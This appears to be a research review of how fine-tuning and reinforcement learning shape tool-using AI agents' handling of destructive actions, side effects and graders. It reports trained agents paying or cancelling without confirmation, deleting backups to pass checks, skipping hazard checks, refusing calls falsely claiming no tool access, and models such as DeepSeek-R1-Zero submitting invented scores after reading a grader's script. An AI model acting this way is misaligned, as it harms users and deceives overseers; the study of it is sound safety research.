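The first of three test sets has 498 office tasks of the nine kinds used in training. The second has 775 office tasks, with six distracting tools from other fields and eight new kinds of request, such as one that names a contact who shares a first name with somebody else. The third has 547 tasks in the shop, whose 17 tools share no names or arguments with the office tools. Training includes no shop rollouts, but the same five rules apply in the shop.

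Kovalenko and Redchych used supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They combined 5,976 correct office rollouts with about 15,000 from public tool-use datasets, in five versions:

- **Raw** uses the public data as it came.
- **Clean** removes public rollouts in which a model refuses because it supposedly lacks the tools. The other three versions each modify this one.
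- **Decline** removes the necessary tool from a tenth of the office tasks, so that the agent should decline them.
- **Labels** writes each tool's effect into its description and renames the office tools in a third of the office rollouts.
- **Near-miss** adds 1,500 requests where the available tools are on the right topic but can't do the job, so that the agent should again decline.

### Higher success, fewer confirmations

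The table shows the results when the agent could make several dependent calls in one turn. The last two columns refer to the shop.

| Training | Office success, familiar tasks | Shop success | Unconfirmed destructive calls | Tasks with a change outside the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 74.4% | 7 | 2.2% |
| Raw | 99.4% | 79.0% | 37 | 0.7% |
| Clean | 99.2% | 82.6% | 24 | 7.7% |
| Decline | 99.6% | 77.9% | 42 | 3.8% |
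| Labels | 99.2% | 83.9% | 19 | 5.3% |
| Near-miss | 99.0% | 73.9% | 64 | 4.6% |

Some of what the agents learned clearly carried over. After clean training, the agent completed 83% of the shop tasks, up from 74%. It also made fewer unnecessary calls and wrote about a third as much text.

However, every version of the training made the agent more likely to pay, cancel an order or request a refund without asking. The totals are small because most of the 547 tasks don't call for anything irreversible, but the problem is clearer in the 28 purchase tasks. The untrained model succeeded at 75% of them, while agents trained on the raw or clean data succeeded at 21% to 39% and paid without asking in 13 to 19 of them. In one case, the agent got approval and bought the right item, then placed the order twice more because the user was unhappy with the wording of its answer. The agents also stopped reading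 an order before changing its delivery address, and success at that task fell from 88% to between 38% and 45%.

Training had the opposite effect in the office. The untrained model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls on the familiar tasks, and the agent trained on the raw data made none. On the harder office tasks, violations of the three safety rules nearly disappeared and success rose from 52% to about 81%. However, the agents never asked which of two people with the same first name the user meant, and after clean training they handled only 19% of requests about a non-existent sender correctly, down from 74%. They did keep asking for confirmation before destructive calls when the requests were new but the tools were familiar.

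Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the agents linked the habit of asking for confirmation to the tools' names. Their other results are evidence against another possible explanation, that training made the agents too likely to call tools of any kind because nearly all the public examples contain a call. The near-miss agent was as good as the untrained model at declining requests that no available function could serve, yet it made the most unconfirmed calls. A later version that declined only 36% of such requests made 16 unconfirmed calls.

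The agents may instead have learned to ask first only for certain kinds of request. In training, they asked before deleting an event, before moving one and emailing the attendees, and before replying to an email. They never had to ask before creating an event, and placing an order may have resembled that more than the other actions. This would fit the clean agent's results in the shop, where it succeeded at 86% of refunds for delivered orders but only 32% of purchases. Either way, the agent wasn't applying a general rule about irreversible effects, although that rule was in its prompt. This doesn't prove that the agents failed to understand payment, because Kovalenko and Redchych tested how they acted, not what they could predict.

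The same pattern appeared in three other small models. After clean training, the number of unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop rose from 1 to 45 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 2 to 6 for Phi-4-mini and from 2 to 39 for Falcon3-3B. This is weaker evidence than the Qwen3-4B comparison, because the untrained models completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks and so rarely got far enough to spend anything.

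The raw data caused a different failure that the office tests also missed. On BFCL's standard single-turn calls, the agent's score fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. It answered 374 of 400 simple Python requests without calling a tool, and in 255 of those answers it said it had no access to the tool it had just received. About 780 of the public rollouts contained similar refusals. Cleaning the data raised the score to 84.8%.

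### Attempts to restore the habit

The labels version was meant to tie confirmation to a tool's effects. Each tool's description included its declared effect and whether it was idempotent, and in a third of the office rollouts the tools had one of two sets of alternative names. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, and the share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. The fall in safety violations wasn't statistically significant. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that two sets of alternative names were too few to break the link between names and behaviour. They also changed the labels and names together, so the experiment can't show which helped, if either did.

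They then tried negative examples. Each example is a conversation followed by a good next turn and a bad one, such as proposing to delete a meeting and deleting it immediately. Some of the bad turns broke a safety rule, while others were wasteful or simply wrong. One method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of the bad turn with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr),$$

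where $x$ is the conversation, $y$ is the bad turn, and $S$ is the set of positions where the bad turn differs from the good one. Negative preference optimisation also suppresses the bad turn, but limits how far it can fall below its original probability. Direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer the good turn to the bad one. All three started from the clean agent, as did a control that received the same amount of further training on good examples alone.

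| Further training | Shop success | Unconfirmed destructive calls | Tasks with a change outside the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples only (control) | 83.7% | 24 | 5.9% |
| Unlikelihood | 62.9% | 16 | 20.7% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 71.3% | 16 | 2.6% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 67.1% | 5 | 1.5% |

Direct preference optimisation reduced unconfirmed calls to 5, but its success rate was 16.6 points below the control's and also below the untrained model's. The untrained model completed 74.4% of the tasks with 7 unconfirmed calls. So the method roughly reversed the rise in unconfirmed calls caused by fine-tuning, but more than erased the gain in success. This looks more like general reluctance to act than a better ability to identify irreversible calls.

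Unlikelihood training did worse because some of the bad turns resembled good ones. In the office, for example, completing tasks one at a time counted as a mistake when a single call could complete them all. After training against such mistakes, the agent's success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

Teaching the agent to decline unsuitable requests also made it unexpectedly worse at some tasks. Near-miss training raised the share of unsuitable BFCL requests it declined from 75.0% to 89.6%, about the same as the untrained model's share. But its success rate fell from 86% to 5% at refunding delivered orders, and from 32% to 7% at purchases. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the agent learned to either decline or call a tool, and stopped asking questions first.

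Small differences between these methods may be due to chance. When Kovalenko and Redchych repeated negative preference optimisation with a different random seed, the agent made 53 unconfirmed calls, compared with 16 the first time. They ran direct preference optimisation and each of the five original versions only once.

The experiment also has broader limits. It used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, and trained only a small set of added weights on models with at most 4 billion parameters. The requests come from templates, and the best solution to a familiar office task takes about two tool calls. A script plays the user and approves any proposal it recognises, even one about the wrong item, so the counts may miss actions that a real person would have refused. Larger models may generalise better, but a high score on familiar tools would not show whether they do.

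### Names and descriptions

Models rely on tool names even without special training. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) tested models on tools whose names contained small misspellings but whose descriptions were unchanged. Llama3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing the right tool fell from 58.1% to 37.1%.

*Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to weaken this reliance during supervised fine-tuning. It replaces function and parameter names with random strings, and makes the same replacements in the correct answers. A calendar tool might become "xq7_f", so the model can only choose it by reading its description. The method also randomises the parameters' default values and includes those values in the descriptions.

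To test the result, Lin and colleagues hid the names in an existing benchmark. An earlier function-calling model, xLAM, lost much of its accuracy, while Hammer lost far less. Hammer's training also helped with ordinary names. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 74.9 across five function-calling tests, compared with 67.7 for xLAM, which was built on a model from the same family. Both models were trained on the same 60,000 examples, but Hammer's training also included 7,500 in which no function fits, so masking may not account for the whole difference.

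When Lin and colleagues masked more of the training examples, the model learned more slowly on the benchmark it trained on but did better on a different one. We would expect this if names are a shortcut that helps the model with familiar tools but misleads it with unfamiliar ones.

These tests measure whether the model chooses the right function and fills in its arguments, which is the first of the four abilities. Reading descriptions better could also help an agent foresee a tool's effects, but only those the description mentions. If the description of "cancel" says only that the meeting disappears from the calendar, masking the name could even make the agent worse at foreseeing effects, because the word "cancel" suggests that other people are involved.

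### Transfer after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may leave agents less dependent on tool names. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then replaced the tools' names with synonyms or random identifiers. They also kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid using it, which catches an agent that calls tools by name without reading the description. In another test, they changed a tool to multiply a value by 0.1 instead of 0.5 and noted the change only in its description.

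Lv and colleagues found that both kinds of agent performed worse when the tools changed. The fine-tuned agents relied heavily on memorised names. The agents trained by reinforcement learning paid more attention to what the tools meant, but they were poor at recognising when a task had become impossible, which the paper attributes to a reward that favours reaching an answer. The change from 0.5 to 0.1 comes close to testing whether an agent can revise its beliefs about what a tool does. However, the tools only looked up places and did calculations, so none of the tests involved a side effect.

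In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on some of AppWorld's apps, then tested it on tasks that required others. It succeeded at 70.8% of tasks with familiar tools and 61.2% of those that needed held-out ones. After training, the model's internal representations of its calls clustered by app rather than by function. The representations of searching for a product and searching for a song were far apart, while those of different calls to the same shopping app were close together. When the agent met an unfamiliar app, it often tried several unrelated tools before it found the right one.

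ToolCompass adds a loss that groups calls by function. Let $z_i$ be the representation of call $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $c_i$ be its function, such as "search". For each function $k$, the method keeps a running average direction $\mu_k$. The main part of the loss for $N$ calls is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\mu_{c_i} \cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mu_k \cdot z_i/\tau)},$$

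where $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when each call points in nearly the same direction as other calls with its function and away from the rest. With this loss added, success rose to 78.2% on familiar tools and 70.0% on held-out ones. The agent also tried fewer unrelated tools.

This is good evidence that experience with one tool can help with another. But the two gains are similar, at 7.3 and 8.9 points, so much of the benefit isn't specific to unfamiliar tools. The gap between familiar and held-out tools is also hard to interpret because the tasks differ. On FTRL, another benchmark, the same agent without the added loss scored 38.7 with familiar tools and 61.2 with held-out ones, presumably because the held-out tasks were easier.

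A comparison of training methods on the same AppWorld tasks avoids this problem. Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on successful rollouts, and that agent scored 55.4% with familiar tools and 40.1% with held-out ones. This was a drop of 15.3 points, compared with 9.7 after reinforcement learning. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the drop was 9.6 points after fine-tuning and 1.5 after reinforcement learning. Kovalenko and Redchych's results may therefore overstate how badly agents trained by reinforcement learning would do in the shop, although task success in AppWorld doesn't show whether an agent would ask before paying.

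Grouping tools by function could also teach an agent something false about their effects. Deleting an event is the same function in Microsoft's and Google's calendars, but the tools differ in whom they notify. An agent that treats them alike may find the right tool faster but be wrong about who gets an email.

### Effect labels on real tools

An agent could learn what an unfamiliar tool does before first calling it by reading a label attached to the tool. The Model Context Protocol has had four such advisory labels, called hints, since March 2025. During the design discussion, one of the protocol's creators asked how a client, the program that connects a model to its tools, could use a label it can't trust. The designers settled on calling every label a hint, and under the protocol, clients should distrust hints from untrusted servers.

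Clients mainly use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A client might let a trusted read-only tool run immediately and show a warning before a destructive one. This can protect the user even if the agent has learned nothing about its tools' effects. The agent may never see the hints, as happened with Kovalenko and Redchych's first agents.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined the labels on 98,291 tools from the protocol's official registry. They found at least one label on 74.0% of the tools, but one publisher raises that share because it supplies 45% of the tools and sets all four labels on every one. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% have a label. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports lower coverage in a random sample of 195 servers, where 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no labels. Each server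 had labels on either all of its tools or none.

The label for destructive changes appears on 65.8% of the tools in the census, but most of those tools are read-only, and the label has no meaning for them. Only 12.9% of all tools have a label that distinguishes destructive changes from other writes, and 3.1% are labeled destructive. These two figures barely change when the dominant publisher is excluded. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so the census can't show how many of the labels are true.

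Even a correct label leaves out most of what a tool does. "Destructive" on a calendar tool could mean that it permanently erases an event, emails twelve people, or both. The hint about repetition can mark a call as safe to retry, but an agent can't learn from any of the hints how to check whether a timed-out call worked or how to reverse it.

An agent trained to ask for approval only before using tools labelled destructive would cancel meetings without asking if the tool's provider had left out the label. An agent trained to follow the protocol's default and treat every unlabelled tool as destructive would also ask before many harmless lookups, and users might start approving its requests without reading them.

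## Why do outcome rewards miss side effects that the grader does not check?

An outcome reward depends only on what the grader checks, so an agent can read that a tool is destructive and still earn full reward for using it carelessly. Suppose an agent has to free ten gigabytes on a server, and the grader checks only the free space. In four rollouts, the agent passes once by deleting a backup, passes once by clearing temporary files, and fails twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training reinforces deleting the backup as strongly as clearing the temporary files, because the reward doesn't account for the lost backup.

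### How a side effect spreads or dies out

Training uses many such groups, and the agent may also delete the backup in rollouts that fail, where training discourages the deletion. The overall effect depends on whether rollouts with the deletion pass more often than rollouts without it. Suppose a share $q$ of rollouts include the deletion and pass at rate $s_1$, while the others pass at rate $s_0$. The average reward of the rollouts with the deletion then exceeds the overall mean by

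$$s_1 - \bigl[q s_1 + (1-q) s_0\bigr] = (1-q)(s_1 - s_0).$$

The table shows the average advantage when half of the rollouts include the deletion.

| Relation to success | Pass rate with the deletion | Pass rate without it | Average advantage with it | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50% | 50% | 0 | No systematic pressure |
| Helps | 80% | 50% | +0.31 | Deletion becomes more common |
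| Hurts | 20% | 50% | −0.31 | Deletion becomes rarer |

When the deletion is unrelated to success, training makes it more likely after passing rollouts and less likely after failing ones. These changes cancel out over many groups, so the deletion stays about as common as before, apart from chance drift. The false belief about the archive tool persisted through training for the same reason. *RLVP* (2026) would call a rule against deleting backups an "outcome-neutral constraint".

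Now suppose the destructive route passes 80% of the time and the careful route 50%. In twenty rollouts, ten by each route, the agent passes eight times by the destructive route and five times by the careful one. Each pass gets an advantage of about +0.73 and each failure about −1.36. Training reinforces the five careful successes, but the five careful failures outweigh them. The advantages of the careful rollouts add up to −3.1, and those of the destructive rollouts to +3.1. Training therefore keeps shifting the agent toward the destructive route until it almost always takes it, unless practice makes the careful route equally reliable.

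The calculation depends on which rollouts pass, regardless of why they pass. If a calendar tool always emails attendees when an event is cancelled, every successful cancellation includes the emails and many failed rollouts don't. Training therefore makes the emails more common, although they don't affect the grade. In Google Calendar, notifying guests is optional, so a deletion would pass with or without notifications. An agent that usually notifies people would keep doing so, whether or not the user wanted it.

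When every rollout in a group passes, every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group, even if one rollout destroyed a backup and the other three didn't. As an agent masters a task, training on that task therefore has less and less effect on how the agent does it. Groups with equal rewards can be common. In *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the coding agent Codex wrote training tasks for smaller models, and only 21.4% of those tasks gave different rewards in different rollouts.

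### What graders leave out

A correct run makes the requested change and leaves everything else alone. Software engineers call these two requirements the postcondition and the frame condition. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether graders check both. WorkArena is a set of browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow. Abrich added a mistake to correct runs, executed the edited runs, and confirmed the resulting state separately from the grader.

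The graders rejected 252 of the 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the other nine were harmless because the form's default value was already correct. They were much worse at detecting extra changes. One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for a work dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich sent one of them twice, and the run still passed because the tests match each request to a recipient but don't count the requests.

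Repeating the last write added data in five of 16 AppWorld task templates, and the tests accepted the repeat in two of those five. When WorkArena's grader ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that filled in a form field nobody had asked for. A script on the page flags such changes, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. Abrich chose the edits after reading the graders' code, so these counts don't show how often graders miss side effects in general.

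The dinner task belongs to AppWorld's released training set. Pu and colleagues trained their AppWorld agent on 90 tasks, the same number as that set contains, and gave a reward of 1 if every test passed. The duplicate request would not lower the agent's reward under this scheme.

Abrich didn't train an agent, so we don't know whether training would make duplicates more common. AppWorld's published runs from 2024 offer some evidence that it might not. Of 249 runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated the call, and all 29 failed. Training on runs like these would discourage repetition, even though 20 of the 29 failed only on checks other than the number of requests. An outcome reward can thus suppress a side effect by accident, as long as the agent's carelessness also causes an error that the grader checks for.

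Developers can add a count to the dinner task's tests once they know about the duplicate, but anticipating every such mistake is harder. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that a rubric written before an agent attempts a task can't list all the ways the task can go wrong, such as the agent adding an extra item to a shopping cart.

### When carelessness pays

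*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when careless behaviour earns more reward on average. Its agents receive harmless requests, but a hidden fact sometimes makes the requested action a violation, as in 10% of episodes in CAPE-Bench, one of the paper's tests. The agent can check first, but checking slightly lowers its reward. The reward does penalize violations, so this is a milder problem than a side effect that the grader does not check.

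The table shows how often three models caused harm in the hazardous episodes, and how often they completed the task in the safe ones.

| Model | Harm before training | Harm after | Completion before | Completion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 86.3% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 86.1% | 66.3% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.6% | 98.6% | 85.0% | 98.7% |

Because only a tenth of episodes are hazardous, Qwen3-8B's overall rate of harm rose from about 3% to 9%, while its completion rate in safe episodes rose by 21 points. An average reward favours that exchange. For example, if a check lowers the reward by 0.1 and skipping it brings a penalty of 0.5 one time in ten, skipping lowers the reward by only 0.05 on average.

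A penalty of more than 1 should reverse the preference for skipping the check, but dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards largely cancels the increase. If one of eight rollouts causes harm, its advantage approaches −2.65 as the penalty grows, and the others' advantages approach +0.38. Rollouts that checked then receive nearly the same advantage as those that skipped the check without causing harm. In groups where no rollout meets the hazard, the penalty never applies and training still favours skipping the check.

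Dong and colleagues confirmed this on SafeTask, their own set of 1,295 tasks with hidden hazards. Qwen3-8B caused harm in 91.6% of hazardous episodes before training and 99.7% after it. With penalties eight times as large, the rate after training was still 94.3%. If the grader doesn't detect the harm, the penalty is zero, and the agent loses reward by checking for hazards, even when the check takes very little effort.

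Unnecessary tool calls can spread in a similar way. In *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) split questions into sub-questions that tools could answer, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with four different rewards. If the agent makes $p$ calls and solves $q$ sub-questions, the rewards are as follows.

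| Reward | What it favours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | Completion only | The agent overused tools |
| $q/p$ | Precision only | The agent left tasks unfinished |
| $q^2/p$ | Both, multiplied | Training was unstable |
| $2q/(p+1)$ | Both, balanced | Best overall performance |

With the completion-only reward, an extra call might solve another sub-question and can never lower the score. An agent that solves four sub-questions scores 4 whether it makes four calls or twelve. Under the balanced reward, it scores 1.6 with four calls and about 0.6 with twelve. The extra calls did no damage in this experiment because the tools were local functions that returned answers, but an agent with the same habit in an office could send many unnecessary emails.

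### Does training discourage flawed steps anyway?

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, dispute the common view that outcome rewards reinforce flawed steps because some of those steps occur in successful rollouts. Flawed steps also occur in failed rollouts, usually more often. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability $q$, and the mistake raises the chance of failure by $r$. Ignoring the standard deviation, Liu and colleagues show that the expected advantage from the mistake is

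$$\mathbb{E}[A] = qr(q-1).$$

This is negative whenever $r$ is positive and the agent doesn't make the mistake every time. So outcome rewards should discourage the mistake, even though they sometimes reinforce it in a single rollout.

The argument is correct for mistakes that lower success. In the last row of the table of side effects above, $r$ is 0.3 and $q$ is 0.5, so the expected advantage is −0.075. If the deletion is unrelated to success, $r$ is zero and so is the expected advantage. If deleting the backup helps, $r$ is −0.3 and the expected advantage is +0.075. Liu and colleagues note in an appendix that training encourages an action that reduces the risk of failure. When deleting the backup raises the success rate measured by the grader, it is such an action, so their result does not show that training will discourage it.

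Even mistakes that lower success can persist. Liu and colleagues found that agents in ALFWorld kept repeating useless actions, although these were more common in failed rollouts. They attribute this to "gradient coupling", in which an update that makes a good action more likely can also raise the probability of a similar bad one, because successive steps in a rollout look very similar. The formula also gives little correction to a mistake the agent makes nearly every time. With $r = 0.3$, the expected advantage is −0.075 when the agent makes the mistake half the time but only −0.027 when it makes it 90% of the time.

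Tool errors persist in a similar way. *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In rollouts with correct answers, the share of tool calls that produced errors fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The paper concludes that the models learned to treat errors as acceptable. This is plausible, since an agent that can fix its code and continue loses little by making the error, though gradient coupling could have contributed.

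Shang and colleagues then lowered the error rate further without changing the reward. They generated twice as many rollouts as they needed and discarded half, preferring to keep correct rollouts with few errors. But they could identify those rollouts only because Python reports its errors. Their filter would count a call to "cancel" as error-free if it returned "202 Accepted", no matter who received an email as a result.

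### Side effects and exploiting the grader

An agent that deletes a backup to free space has done its task, but with a side effect. If it instead changes the program that reports free space, it exploits the grader and gets credit for work it hasn't done. A perfect grader would fail the agent in both cases, but researchers have studied exploitation far more.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. One task was to prepare data, train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, saw that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file. Overall, R1-Zero took such shortcuts in 13.9% of runs (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%), compared with 0.6% (0.1% to 2.6%) for DeepSeek-V3.

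V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but developers then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, which makes reinforcement learning a likely cause of the gap. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models' later training also differed in other ways. Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited the grader on the standard tasks, although they did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on harder versions.

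Training is more likely to favour exploiting the grader than causing an incidental side effect, because inventing a result is usually easier than producing one. However, the agent has to find a weakness before it can exploit it (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026). *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that a grader's initial error rate doesn't fully explain how training turns out. A grader with one rare but exploitable flaw could therefore do more harm than one with many flaws that no agent can use.

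The remedies also differ. Thaman reduced exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% across all the models by hiding files that contained answers, protecting the grading code and verifying each step, with little change in task success. These measures wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the backup, because deleting it doesn't involve touching the grader.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) provide more direct evidence about reinforcement learning in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They converted *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds, into text. Each world has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps but earns its observed reward by crossing arrows. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut brings a penalty only while a supervisor is present.

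Before training, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored near the minimum on both the observed and the hidden reward. Reinforcement learning created a gap between the two. In Boat Race, the two larger models reached an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward near zero, because they stepped back and forth over one arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one.

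Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration. The models found a rewarding shortcut almost immediately and never tried the intended route, so no group contained a rollout that could give that route an advantage. Assigning credit to individual steps didn't help, and prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the outcome. The same could happen with side effects. If an agent deletes the backup in every rollout, training can't reinforce keeping it, even if the grader checks the backup.

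One of the worlds, a version of Sokoban, tests side effects. The agent can push a box out of its way reversibly or irreversibly, and only the hidden reward depends on which kind of push it makes. Four larger models, tested without further training, scored 6 to 10 points lower on the hidden reward than on the observed one. Çağatan and Zhao didn't train any model in this world, so their results can't show whether reinforcement learning makes irreversible side effects more common.

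### Earlier work on side effects

Researchers described this problem before language-model agents existed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned that an objective covering one aspect of an environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest. An agent might then cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand", as happens when the destructive route passes the grader's check more often. One early idea was to penalize any difference from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that such an agent may finish its task and then undo the result. Krakovna and colleagues instead penalized an agent for making states unreachable, as Kovalenko and Redchych recount. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) penalizes changes in an agent's ability to achieve randomly generated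 goals, so that designers don't have to list every bad effect. *Be Considerate* (2021) objects that some of this work considers only the agent's own future abilities. An agent that cancels a meeting and emails twelve people can still do almost everything it could do before, so a penalty based on its own abilities would be small even if one recipient had already cancelled a flight because of the email.

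## Can training be made to cover side effects?

If developers know about a side effect, the simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every rollout that causes it. In the earlier example of four attempts to free ten gigabytes on a server, one passes by deleting a backup, one passes by clearing temporary files, and two fail. With a penalty of 0.5 for deleting the backup, the rewards become 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.375 and their standard deviation is about 0.415, so the rollout that deleted the backup still has an advantage of about +0.30, and training makes the deletion more likely.

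For a penalty of size $p$, the mean reward is $(2-p)/4$. The deletion's advantage is negative only if

$$1 - p < \frac{2-p}{4},$$

which requires a penalty of more than two thirds.

| Penalty | Deletes the backup and passes | Clears temporary files and passes | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | −1.61 | +1.15 | +0.23 |

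With a penalty of 1, training rewards deleting the backup no more than failing. With a penalty above 2, failed rollouts get a positive advantage because the deletion scores so much lower, so training starts to reinforce attempts that achieve nothing.

The right penalty also changes from group to group. If the rollout with the deletion is the only success among the four, its advantage is +1.73 with or without a penalty of 0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. Developers can't solve this by carefully choosing one penalty, since they don't know in advance which rollouts will pass.

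### Penalizing the action itself

*RLVP*, a July 2026 paper from the University of Washington and Pine AI, whose agents make phone calls for people, keeps the penalty separate from the outcome reward. A program called a rule engine checks each action against the state just before it. An action's tokens receive a penalty if the action breaks a rule, for example by dropping a database, and a credit if it meets an obligation, such as reading a file before changing it. The outcome reward still applies to the whole rollout.

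RLVP normalizes the two signals separately and then combines them. To see why this helps, suppose both use the usual formula and have equal weight. The outcome advantages in the group of four are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Only the first rollout has a penalty, so its advantage for rule-following is −1.73, however small the penalty is. The tokens that delete the backup have a total advantage of −0.73, while the rest of that rollout, such as the search for large files, keeps its +1. The weights still matter, because if that rollout were the group's only success, the two terms would cancel on the deletion tokens.

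The penalty also works when every rollout passes or every rollout fails. If $O$ is the outcome reward, $\Phi$ is the score for following the rules and $w$ is its weight, the variance of the combined reward within a group is

$$\text{Var}(O + w\Phi) = \text{Var}(O) + w^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2w\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi).$$

When all the outcomes are the same, the first and last terms are zero, but the middle term remains as long as some rollouts break a rule and others don't. An agent that has mastered a task can therefore still learn to do it without deleting the backup.

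The most realistic test used TerminalBench, where the agent's commands run in real containers. The table compares two ways of training Qwen3-4B, with the results for each averaged over five runs.

| Measure | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The penalty cut violations by more than 80%, and the small difference in success rate is within the variation between runs. The agent also took more productive actions, so it didn't avoid violations by doing nothing. But it rarely completed a task with either kind of training, so a destructive shortcut couldn't have raised its success rate much. The comparison therefore doesn't test the hardest case, where deleting the backup is the more reliable way to pass.

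On simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents also trained to follow rules had high success rates and almost no violations, while agents trained on outcomes alone broke a rule in nearly every episode. The rules included reading something before changing it and not repeating a request that was just refused. Following these rules doesn't affect the outcome, so the agent gives up little reward by obeying them. Both experiments also count only violations of their own rules. If an agent stopped using a forbidden delete command but emptied the same folder with a short Python script, it would appear to have improved unless a rule covered the script.

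A penalty alone makes agents give up. In a theorem-proving experiment, the RLVP team penalized a 30-billion-parameter model for each step that produced an error and gave it no reward for finishing a proof. Its success fell to almost zero in all three runs, since a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. The team draws four rules for designing penalties from this and other experiments:

1. Penalize specific actions that a program can detect. Penalizing a lack of progress teaches the agent to take fewer steps.
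2. Keep the outcome reward, so that the agent has a reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the right alternative.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes does the right thing early in training, and choose a target that it can't game.

An experiment with a misleading tool shows why an agent may need help to find the right behaviour. The tool returns a message saying that it has written to a protected file, but it writes nothing unless the agent has first read an access list and requested access. The untrained model never read the list, even when its prompt contained the rule. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely, because rewards can't reinforce an action the agent never takes. With one demonstration added, the agent succeeded on every new task. Training can therefore teach a precondition that the tool's response hides, if someone who knows about it shows the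 agent what to do. The agent might still be unable to say what would happen if it skipped the request.

Penalties can do harm when they don't fit the task. On airline tasks in the style of τ-bench, general rules such as confirming before a call led the agent to avoid risky calls altogether, and its reward collapsed. Rules based on the airline's policy prevented the collapse but did no better on average than the outcome reward alone. According to the RLVP paper, this is because the main difficulty in these tasks is working out which permitted change the customer wants. The calendar would present the same problem, because a rule against calling "cancel" without asking can't determine whether the user wants the attendees to be notified.

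Someone also has to write the rules, and the team identified its penalties by hand. In one experiment, three general rules based on labels for each tool, such as "observe" or "mutate", worked almost as well as the handwritten ones. This could save a lot of work, but the rules would depend on accurate labels. A developer who doesn't know that "cancel" sends emails won't label it as reaching other people or write a rule about it.

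Even an effective rule may teach the agent to avoid a command without teaching it what the command changes. Similarly, some of the negative examples in EffectWorld made agents safer mainly by making them reluctant to act.

### Judging each action or the whole rollout

A language model can judge behaviour that is hard to describe in a rule. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes rubrics for scoring each turn as well as the final outcome. The criteria include whether a tool call is accurate and how much useful information it adds. During training, the rate of action errors fell by about 20% and the score on validation tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. The report doesn't compare this with training on outcomes alone, so the improvement may not be due to the rubrics.

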